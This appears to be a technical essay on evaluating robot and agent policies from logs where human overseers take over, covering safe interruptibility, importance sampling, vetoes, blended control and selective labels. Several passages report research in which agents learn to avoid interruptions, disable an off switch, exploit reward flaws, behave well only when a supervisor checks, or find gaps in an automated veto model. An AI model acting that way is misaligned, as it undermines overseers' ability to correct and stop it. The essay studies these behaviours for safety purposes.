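Orseau and Armstrong worry instead that an agent will learn to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half of the time it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that treats the shutdowns as part of the task will stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

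Their interruption operator turns any policy π into the behaviour policy b with g(s) = θ I(s), where I(s) is the initiation function and θ is the cap on the probability of interruption. They stress that I and θ are part of the agent. Once someone presses the button, θ is the probability that the software carries out the interruption. At a corner where I(s) = 1, the release probability ε is therefore 1 − θ.

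They keep θ below 1 because interrupting the agent every time in some situation can prevent it from learning the best policy. But they also want θ to approach 1, since a stop button should work. One of their schedules achieves both. On the n-th visit to a state, the software releases the agent with probability c′/√n, so θ = 1 − c′/√n. The agent also explores, meaning that it picks an action at random, with probability c/√n. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. With m possible actions, each action then has a probability of at least

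(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit because its terms can be grouped into blocks that each add up to at least 1/2. The second Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability, then implies that each action recurs for ever, even though the probability of a takeover approaches 1.

The next table shows this schedule, with both constants set to 1, for a delivery robot that prefers to brake at the corner. The robot proceeds only if the software releases it and it happens to explore.

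| Visits to the corner | Takeover probability at that visit | Expected releases so far | Expected trials of proceeding so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 19 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 199 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,999 | 7.2 |

If the release probability fell as 1/n instead, the expected number of trials would never exceed 1.3, and the robot would eventually stop proceeding altogether.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that with a suitable schedule, Q-learning's preferred actions converge to those that would be best without interruptions. Their other schedule sets both probabilities to a constant divided by log t, where t counts all steps so far, so the software doesn't need to count visits to each state. They extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment. The original version of that agent explores so rarely that θ would have to be 1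 − 1/log(log t), which is only 62% after a million steps. With more exploration, θ can be 1 − 1/log t, which is 93% after the same number of steps.

### Why importance sampling needs more releases

Armstrong considers a related evaluation problem in which the agent policy π is frozen and the analyst estimates its value by importance sampling, while takeovers become more likely with each episode. In each state of episode n, the software independently releases the agent with probability ε_n.

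Both ordinary and self-normalised importance sampling converge to the correct value if ε_n = 1/log n. They can fail if ε_n = 1/(n log n), even though every possible episode still occurs infinitely often. In Armstrong's example, the agent arrives in a state with two actions, one with a reward of −1 and the other with a reward of −3. The agent would choose each with probability 1/2, so the correct value is −2. The overseer always chooses the action with a reward of −3.

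The cheap action occurs in episode n with probability 1/(2n log n). These probabilities also add up to infinity, though extremely slowly, so the action recurs for ever. When it does occur, its weight is

(1/2) / [1/(2n log n)] = n log n

On average, the cheap action contributes 1/(2n log n) × n log n × (−1) = −0.5 to an episode's weighted reward and the costly action contributes −1.5, so the expected value is correct in every episode. But the −0.5 comes only from rare, very large weights. Without any cheap actions, ordinary importance sampling would settle near −1.5. A cheap action in episode 1,000 has a weight of about 6,900 and moves the average over the first 1,000 episodes by −6.9, to about −8.4. The estimate then drifts back until the next cheap action. If that comes in episode 1,000,000, it moves the average by −13.8.

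The jumps never stop and keep getting bigger, but they become so rare that an analyst might never see one. The chance of at least one cheap action is about 29% between episodes 1,000 and 1,000,000, and about 29% again between a million and a trillion. Self-normalised importance sampling avoids such extreme values, but it does not converge either. Its estimate jumps to nearly −1 when a cheap action occurs and drifts towards −3 in the long gaps between them.

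With ε_n = 1/log n, a release in episode 1,000,000 has a weight of at most about 14, which hardly affects an average over a million episodes. Weights multiply if an episode contains several takeover states, so Armstrong's condition for convergence is stricter than a single takeover state would require. The condition is that (1/ε_n)^√(log n) grows more slowly than n^(1−δ) for some δ > 0. Both 1/log n and any fixed release probability satisfy it. Armstrong also proves that no releases are needed if the overseer takes each of the agent's possible actions with at least some fixed probability, as the coin-tossing overseer does.

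A release probability of 1/log n falls very slowly. It is still 7.2% after a million deliveries and drops below 5% only after about 485 million. For any log of realistic length, an operator using this schedule would release the robot more often than one who fixed ε at 5%.

Q-learning can work with rarer releases because it does not use weights. In Armstrong's example, it would keep separate estimates for the two actions, and a few trials of the action with the higher reward would be enough to learn that its reward is −1. An analyst who trusts the recorded state can also average each action's rewards separately and then combine the averages as 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−3) = −2.

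### Episodes without a maximum length

A fixed release probability limits the weight of a single decision, but the weight of an episode can grow without limit if the episode's length can. Armstrong describes an agent that always chooses to continue. Each time it continues, with probability p it earns a reward of 1 and returns to the same choice. Otherwise the episode ends. At each choice, the agent keeps control with probability q. If it doesn't, the overseer takes over and ends the episode.

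Each extra round multiplies the probability of the logged episode by pq and its squared weight by 1/q², so the episode's contribution to the average squared reward changes by a factor of about p/q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the factor is 0.83, and long episodes contribute less and less. If q is 0.4, the factor is 1.25, and the variance is infinite. The estimate still converges, but a standard error calculated from the log is meaningless because there is no finite true value for it to approach.

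Any schedule that makes takeovers almost certain eventually pushes q below p. Armstrong's proof handles this by splitting episodes by length. Short episodes have a finite variance that grows slowly, and long ones are so unlikely under π that their expected contribution shrinks exponentially.

Another problem arises if takeovers in different states are linked. Suppose a route has two corners, and the robot alone would earn 1 at each. On every trip the overseer tosses a single coin, taking over at the first corner on heads and at the second on tails. The robot has control half the time at each corner, so checking each corner separately would find no gap. But the log never contains a trip on which the robot handles both, so weighting whole trips cannot reproduce the total of 2 that it would earn alone. Armstrong uses a similar example to show that importance sampling can fail even if the takeover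 probability stays at 50%. Q-learning would again succeed, because it adds the reward at the first corner to a value for the second that it learned on other trips.

### Loans that a bank never makes

A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies a bank that keeps retraining its decision rule on the loans it made. The results also apply to an operator who uses takeover logs to decide where the robot may keep control, with takeovers corresponding to rejections.

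They first prove that if a deterministic rule wrongly rejects some group of applicants, a new rule can fit the collected data as well as possible and still be worse than the best rule. More rounds of data may not help. Suppose the first rule is too strict, and each round of retraining has only a small probability of leading the bank to accept anyone it would previously have rejected. The probability that the bank has found the best rule after many rounds is then at most the sum of those probabilities. If each is 0.1%, the bank has at most a 10% chance of finding the best rule within 100 rounds. This applies to learning algorithms that change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, because the data don't show the errors a rule makes by rejecting good applicants.

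The bank can avoid the problem with an exploring rule, which accepts every kind of applicant with positive probability. It can then use importance sampling to estimate the profit of any other rule. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that exploring rules can come arbitrarily close to the best possible result. One version accepts everyone predicted to repay and randomises only among the rest, much like an overseer who uses releases only in the takeover region.

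They illustrate the problem with US credit scores. Their hypothetical bank makes a profit if at least 70% of loans are repaid. It lends to everyone above an initial cut-off, fits a standard model to the repayments, and uses the model to set a new rule. With initial cut-offs of 650 or more, the new rule was essentially useless however much data the bank collected. More lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal rules, because the fitted curve then extrapolated well enough to lower scores. Whether a deterministic rule blocks learning therefore depends, as with the slope limits, on whether the rejected cases resemble the accepted ones.

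In two simulations, retraining a deterministic rule led to a poor cut-off, while the exploring rules found the best one available. In the second simulation, applicants in two separate score ranges were worth accepting, and the deterministic rule never found the lower range.

Kilbertus and colleagues also used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to simulate parole decisions over 200 rounds. The deterministic rule did slightly better at first, but the exploring rules soon overtook it. After about 100 rounds, their average over all rounds so far was also higher, even counting the losses from exploring. The researchers treated the records as the complete truth, although earlier decisions had probably affected which outcomes were recorded.

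Whether to explore for ever depends on how much the distant future counts. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) considers a bank whose applicants all look alike. If the bank discounts future profits, it should accept everyone until the repayment record falls below a threshold, then stop for good. The threshold is lenient at first and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. If the bank cares only about its average profit over an infinite future, it should always keep some probability of accepting, because the cost of learning becomes negligible. An operator who expects to run the robots for a few years is closer to the first case, which favours releasing the robot early and then stopping.

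### How the algorithm treats a takeover

Sarsa, another standard algorithm, differs from Q-learning only in that its update uses the Q of the action taken in the next state instead of the largest Q there. If a human interrupts in that state, Sarsa uses the Q of the human's action, so it learns the value of acting under interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. One route gives a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 2 without interruptions. It passes through a state where the human interrupts at least half of the time, which lowers its value to at most 1.75. Another route gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, avoids interruptions and has a value of 1.8. Sarsa learns to rank the second route higher, whereas Q-learning still ranks the first higher. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the human's action in the update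 with one drawn from the agent's own policy. The agent's recorded proposal would serve as that action.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four algorithms. Among them, Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the agent chooses in its update, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action carried out. Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep what increases the total reward. In one test, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in either it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest work is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and the reward for exploiting the flaw is 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before a real task, a supervisor simulates the agent. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of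 −3.

| Algorithm | What the agent learned | Reward if it gets the task it chose | In a separate test, disables its off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose the real task and exploit the flaw everywhere | −3 | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose the simulation and exploit the flaw | 1 | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Choose the real task and exploit the flaw there, but work honestly when simulated | 3 | Yes |

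In the first test, each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. But ignoring interventions has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky that made many of its later actions random, and the two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank it.

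What an analyst can conclude from recorded proposals depends on how the agent was trained. Q-learning's proposals at the corner show what it has learned about acting alone. An agent trained by evolution strategies gains nothing from a good proposal there if the overseer always takes over, so its proposals may be arbitrary. Such an agent may also learn to behave well only where a supervisor is checking.

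Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa each converge under certain conditions, which always include trying every action infinitely often. They point out that random exploration does not guarantee that every action is tried, because an overseer can replace every random action the agent proposes before it takes effect.

When several agents are learning, takeovers of one can also distort what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The front car's passenger often takes over to brake, but not when the rear car is very close. The rear car therefore learns to follow too closely, because this prevents the braking that slows both cars. The paper proposes telling every agent when a takeover has occurred anywhere and leaving those steps out of training. Unlike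 deleting bad episodes, this does not bias the results, because whether a takeover occurs does not depend on that step's outcome.

### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee about infinitely many trials may mean very little over any realistic period. Under the 1/√n schedule, the robot that prefers to brake would need about 10¹⁷ visits to the corner to proceed 20 times on average. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* acknowledges that such schedules are very slow but notes that they allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so faster ones may work in practice. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that results that let the number of samples go to infinity give limited guidance on how much data a large problem needs.

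The schedules also rely on the world staying the same. If the street beyond the corner were closed to pedestrians after a million visits, proceeding might become safe, but the robot would not be expected to try it even once more until about 7.4 million visits.

Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. A collision that injures a pedestrian violates this assumption. If each trial of proceeding carries the same small risk of such a collision, one will eventually happen, because the lemma guarantees endless trials.

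For worlds where mistakes can be permanent, Orseau and Armstrong use a weaker standard, which compares the agent with an ideal agent placed in the same situation. By that standard, a robot that has wrecked itself does as well as possible if no other policy could achieve more from that state.

Finally, the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. Chen and colleagues restrict most of their own analysis to such tables, which they regard as a first step towards understanding larger systems. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so training on the overseer's braking at the corner can also make the network's estimate for proceeding there more or less accurate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* warns that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. It suggests training more often on experience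 from long after the last interruption, but does not test the idea.

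## Delays, vetoes, shared control and overseers who differ

When the robot reaches the corner, an overseer may react late, block only certain actions or steer together with the robot instead of taking full control immediately. Some overseers are also stricter than others. These differences can put more of the robot's own behaviour into the log, and the behaviour policy shows how much.

### Takeovers that come late

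Suppose the overseer always takes over d steps after the agent enters the takeover region. If k counts the steps since entry, starting from 0, the behaviour policy is

b(a|s,k) = π(a|s) if k < d, and h(a|s) if k ≥ d

The importance weight is 1 for the first d decisions. Plain averages therefore identify the agent's actions and rewards in those steps and the situation it has created by the time the human takes over, but not any later outcome, because the human's actions help produce it.

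Suppose the robot makes ten decisions per second and needs three seconds to get round the corner. If the overseer takes over after half a second, d is 5. In the log, the robot then sets off at 70% of corners but never completes the turn. The deliveries that follow do not measure the overseer's usual braking either, because the overseer now starts from a more dangerous position.

A longer delay can settle some outcomes. If the overseer waits two seconds and 30% of attempts to proceed have failed by then, proceeding can succeed at most 70% of the time. If the analyst knows from earlier data that braking succeeds half of the time, the robot's value lies between 0.75 and 0.848 (0.75 + 0.14 × 0.7) instead of between 0.75 and 0.89, but only because the overseer let those failures happen.

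In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) simulate an emergency stop with a delay of one step. After the agent's action takes effect, the supervisor ends the run with a probability that depends on the state and the action. The log therefore contains the immediate result of every action, including those that trigger a stop, but nothing after the stop. The paper also tests stops that come a fixed number of steps late. A learning method that relied only on avoiding stops performed worse with these delays, because it was harder to work out which action had caused each stop. An analyst has the same difficulty, because the log records a late takeover at a later state than the one that prompted it.

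Some current systems build in a delay. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) describes software for two-armed robots that compares each short sequence of proposed actions with sequences from successful runs. The software hands control to an operator only after a set number of consecutive rejections, and one acceptance resets the count. Until then the robot carries out the rejected proposals, so the log records how the suspect behaviour begins. The takeover rule is deterministic, but the analyst can see this only if the recorded state includes the count.

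### Vetoes on particular actions

With a veto, the overseer lets some of the agent's actions through and replaces others. If v(s,a) is the probability that the overseer blocks action a in state s, and h now describes the replacements, then

b(a|s) = [1 − v(s,a)] × π(a|s) + h(a|s) × Σₐ′ v(s,a′) π(a′|s)

The sum is the total probability of a veto. Suppose the overseer always blocks certain actions, never blocks the rest and chooses every replacement from the permitted ones. Each permitted action is then at least as likely in the log as it would be if the agent acted alone, so its weight is at most 1. The blocked actions have probability zero in the log, as do states the agent can reach only through them.

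If the overseer at the corner vetoes only attempts to proceed, the robot brakes by itself at 30% of visits and the overseer brakes at the other 70%. Braking still has probability 1 in the log, so ordinary importance sampling gives 0.75 as before. But if the log marks each veto, the analyst learns that the robot tried to proceed 70% of the time, and can measure the success of the robot's own braking without assuming that it brakes as well as the human. The outcomes of proceeding are still missing, so the interval stays at 0.75 to 0.89. Dropping the vetoed deliveries would give 0.75/0.86 = 0.872, the same wrong answer as self-normalised importance sampling.

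In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used vetoes to train agents on three Atari games without letting them make certain mistakes. For 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, such as moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, the human substituted a safe action and penalized the agent. The researchers recorded each state, the agent's action and whether the human had blocked it. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it replaced the human as overseer.

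Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents subject to the vetoes caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, the vetoes reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified. Agents that received penalties but no vetoes never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot how bad the catastrophes were and had to cause more to relearn it. Saunders and colleagues estimated that other Atari games would take years of human oversight.

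Like recorded proposals, these records show what the agent attempts but not what the blocked actions would have led to. The designers chose the penalty, so it doesn't measure those outcomes. If the delivery robot's log showed a reward of −1 for every blocked attempt to proceed, the average reward would be 0.72 + 0.2 × (0.15 − 0.7) = 0.61, which is below even the worst case of 0.75. The Blocker also removes harmless actions from the log, because the researchers set its threshold to avoid missing any catastrophe and accepted false alarms. An analyst who has the Blocker can at least run it to list the missing actions.

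In 2026, software often blocks actions from the start. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a review feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a separate reviewer agent gives final approval in boundary cases. If the reviewer always rejects an action, that action will be missing from the log, as it would be after a human veto.

Other systems set aside time for the agent to act without help. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software switches a robot arm between the policy it is learning and two kinds of automated assistance. At intervals, the software reserves a window for the learned policy alone, which it lengthens after several successes in a row. These windows provide some of the missing data, but a human takeover, a safety stop, a large deviation or stalled progress can end a window early. Averaging only over completed windows would therefore overstate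 the policy's performance.

Across five tasks, Lin and colleagues report a success rate of 89.67% and a human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for a method that relies on an operator. The intervention rate excludes automated assistance, so the learned policy did not necessarily act alone the rest of the time. An agent can also have a low takeover rate and still perform poorly. In one simulation by Pronovost and colleagues, the supervisor stopped a lunar lander if it descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground.

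### Blended commands

In blended control, the machine carries out a weighted average of the two commands:

executed command = λ × agent's command + (1 − λ) × human's command

Here λ is the agent's share of control, between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy is the distribution of this average when the agent's command comes from π and the human's from h. Suppose the robot commands 10 km/h whenever it proceeds at the corner, the overseer commands 4 km/h and λ is 0.5, so the robot travels at 7 km/h. If the log contains λ and the human's command, the analyst can recover the robot's command as (7 − 0.5 × 4)/0.5 = 10. But the outcome still results from driving at 7 km/h.

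Varying λ helps only if it goes high enough. If λ varies between 0 and 0.5, the log covers speeds from 4 to 7 km/h. Suppose 50% of deliveries succeed at 4 km/h and 44% at 7 km/h. A straight line through these points predicts 38% at 10 km/h, which would give the robot a value of 0.75 + 0.14 × 0.38 = 0.803. The true rate is 10%, perhaps because the robot cannot stop in time above a certain speed. To observe that rate, the operator must sometimes set λ to 1, which amounts to a release. With λ = 0.9, the robot would travel at 9.4 km/h. If the success rate changes by at most 20 percentage points per km/h, the rate at 10 km/h could still be up to 12 points higher or lower than the rate at 9.4 km/h.

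A blend can also do worse than either command. If the robot would pass a bollard on the left and the overseer would pass it on the right, the average of the two commands may steer into it. Such disagreements are realistic, since *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that people correcting a robot arm often chose different actions from those the robot eventually learned, though both usually succeeded. The paper suggests that the people and the robot had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

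The same paper includes a system that adds commands instead of averaging them. Two-armed robots carried out the sum of a frozen, pretrained model's commands and a scaled correction from a second model that was still learning. The combined runs measured only how the two models performed together, so the researchers also tested the pretrained model by itself.

### Strict and lenient overseers

Overseers differ even when their instructions are the same, much as judges do. In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey found that among judges who were randomly assigned defendants, the most severe imprisoned 57.7% of those convicted and the most lenient 33.6%. If one overseer takes over at every blind corner and another leaves the robot in control at some of them, the combined log contains cases of the robot acting alone there.

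*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses such differences to evaluate software that might advise judges on bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The paper's method, contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known, and removes those the software considers riskiest.

Suppose two overseers each supervise 1,000 visits to risky places, assigned at random. The lenient one leaves the robot in control on 900 visits, of which 180 fail. The strict one leaves it in control on 700, of which 110 fail. To test software that would decide when a human should take over, an analyst removes the 200 visits the software ranks as riskiest from the lenient overseer's 900, which leaves 700 visits with known outcomes. If 70 of those failed, the software chooses better than the strict overseer, who had 110 failures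 with the same number of takeovers.

Contraction can only add takeovers to the lenient overseer's record. We can say only that the robot alone would fail on between 180 and 280 of the 1,000 visits, because nobody saw what it would have done on the 100 where even the lenient overseer took over. If every overseer always takes over at blind corners, their differences elsewhere don't show how the robot would do at those corners.

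The comparison also requires that overseers get their cases as if at random. If the lenient overseer works on Sunday mornings, when the streets are empty, the robot will fail less often on those shifts whoever is watching. *Leniency Designs* (2025) notes that rotating shifts can make assignment as good as random. It also states that the choice of decision-maker must affect outcomes only through the decision. An overseer who warns pedestrians over a loudspeaker while the robot drives would violate this condition, and so would one who takes over again later in the same delivery.

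### Combining overseers who notice different things

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what such data can identify when decision-makers use information missing from the log. If cases are assigned to overseers at random, the rate at which the robot would succeed if left alone must be the same for every overseer's cases. Each overseer's log gives worst-case bounds on that rate, and the true rate must lie within all of them.

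Suppose one overseer listens for footsteps at the blind corner and a less attentive one does not. Neither takes over on every visit.

| Overseer | Robot left in control, per 100 visits | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Possible success rate of robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20% to 80% |
| Less attentive | 70 | 16 | 54 | 16% to 46% |

As in the earlier worst-case bounds, the lower bound counts each takeover as a failure and the upper bound counts each as a success. With the two logs combined, the robot's success rate at the corner is between 20% and 46%, and its overall value is between 0.76 and 0.812. The true figures, 22% and 0.764, fall within these bounds. The bounds remain valid even though the log omits the footsteps.

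Chen and colleagues also give a formula that yields a single number for the robot's success rate. For two overseers, it divides the difference in the robot's successes by the difference in how often they leave it in control. The result here is (16 − 20)/(70 − 40), or about −13%, which is impossible for a success rate. The formula requires that the unrecorded factors affecting the gap between the overseers' decisions be unrelated to those affecting success. This would hold if the less attentive overseer were 30 percentage points more likely to leave the robot in control at every visit, with or without footsteps. Instead, the more attentive overseer leaves it in control less often overall but more often on visits where it would succeed.

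The error can be less obvious. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who each decide whether 600 negligent and 400 careful people are liable for harm. One judge finds 590 people liable, only 20 of them careful. Another finds 510 liable, 180 of them careful. Being wrongly found liable raises a careful person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%. If correct verdicts had no effect, comparing these two judges would suggest that five extra findings of liability prevent one case of negligence, although no finding of liability prevents any.

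Chen and colleagues think the assumption behind their formula is often implausible. They tested the formula and the bounds on 10,459 loan records with ten simulated loan officers, who based their decisions partly on a hidden variable. Classifiers trained with the bounds were more accurate than those trained with the formula, even when the formula's assumption held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

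### When people actually take over

Ordinary human inconsistency might already make takeovers somewhat random. Teegavarapu and colleagues collected data on this from eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. They scored each state by how soon a well-trained policy could finish the task from there. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. But for every participant, the robot had made less progress over the preceding steps when the person took over.

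They built a simple model of this behaviour. If the score has risen by less than a fixed amount over the last k steps, the person takes over with one probability, and otherwise with another. The next table compares this model with two alternatives on held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that were predicted.

| Model of when people take over | Precision | Recall |
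|---|---|---|
| At random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the robot's latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The choice of overseer model can affect which agent looks best. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with simulated overseers who reacted to stalled progress as with four real people, but the other two overseer models changed the order.

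The study's protocol may account for part of the finding, because participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. The robot was also moving objects in a simulation, where waiting does no harm. Deterministic takeovers are more plausible when an overseer sees a delivery robot heading for a blind corner and has more reason to act at once.

Even when the best model predicted a takeover, people left the robot in control more than four times out of five. That measure of progress is therefore far from determining when people take over. This does not prove that takeovers are random, because people may follow a consistent rule based on something the model leaves out, such as events several steps earlier.

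Suppose an overseer always takes over when the robot has been stuck on a loading ramp for ten seconds, but the log records only the robot's position. At one spot on the ramp, half of the recorded visits are by robots that have been stuck that long, and the rest are by robots that have just arrived. The takeover probability there appears to be 50%, so overlap seems to hold. A stuck robot might succeed by itself only 20% of the time, perhaps because a wheel has jammed, compared with 90% for one that has just arrived. The robot's true success rate at that spot is then 55%, but an estimate from the log would be 90%, because only the robots that had just arrived were left to continue by themselves. Recording how long the robot has been stuck removes this bias, but it also shows that takeover is certain after ten seconds, so the log has no data on how stuck robots perform without help.

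If the robot stopped only to let a van pass, and the van has gone, the wait may have no effect on what happens next. If it has none, the analyst can compare visits with and without a takeover as if the takeovers had been assigned at random. The analyst has to know why the robot stalled to tell whether this is the case.

Overseers also vary in ways that are easier to measure. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studies people working with software that carries out tasks on websites. It describes each user by how often they intervene, how much they do themselves, when they step in and whether they hand control back. A person's habits can also change. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users of its coding agent approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted more often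 during complex tasks. In a log that spans several months, the same person may therefore have followed several takeover rules.

### What the overseer saw

Unrecorded footsteps also bias the estimate if they determine when the overseer takes over. Suppose 25% of visits to the blind corner have no footsteps, and the overseer leaves the robot in control only at those visits. Proceeding succeeds at 40% of them and at none of the others. The average weight is still 1, but proceeding appears to succeed 40% of the time instead of the 10% it would across all visits. The estimate of the robot's value is then 0.75 + 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.806 instead of 0.764.

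In *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2020) simulate a physician who decides whether to give a patient a drug, knowing the patient's mood and finances as well as a hormone level. A program that observes only the hormone level does no better than chance, even though it is given the exact average effect of treatment on health at each level. The physician alone does worse than chance. A program that also observes what the physician intends to do outperforms either, because the intention depends on the facts hidden from the program. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that observing human decisions brings no improvement if those decisions depend only on what the program can already observe.

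Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate models that predict neurological recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that unrecorded bedside factors may affect whether a patient's outcome is observed. It therefore evaluates a model separately on cases where the outcome is known with certainty and on cases where it is uncertain and experts guess what would have happened. Experienced drivers could similarly watch recordings of takeovers and judge whether the robot would have got round the corner. Their guesses may be better than an arbitrary assumption, but they could still be wrong.

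Deliberate randomization avoids this problem, provided that the log also records when the overseer wanted to take over. Suppose the overseer presses a button after hearing footsteps, but software leaves the robot in control on a random 5% of those occasions. The analyst gives each of these releases a weight of 20 and each visit without a button press a weight of 1. The estimated success rate of proceeding is then 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0 = 10%, which is correct even though footsteps are not recorded in the log. The gap between 40% success when the overseer did nothing and 0% after a button press would also show how much the overseer knew that was not in the log.
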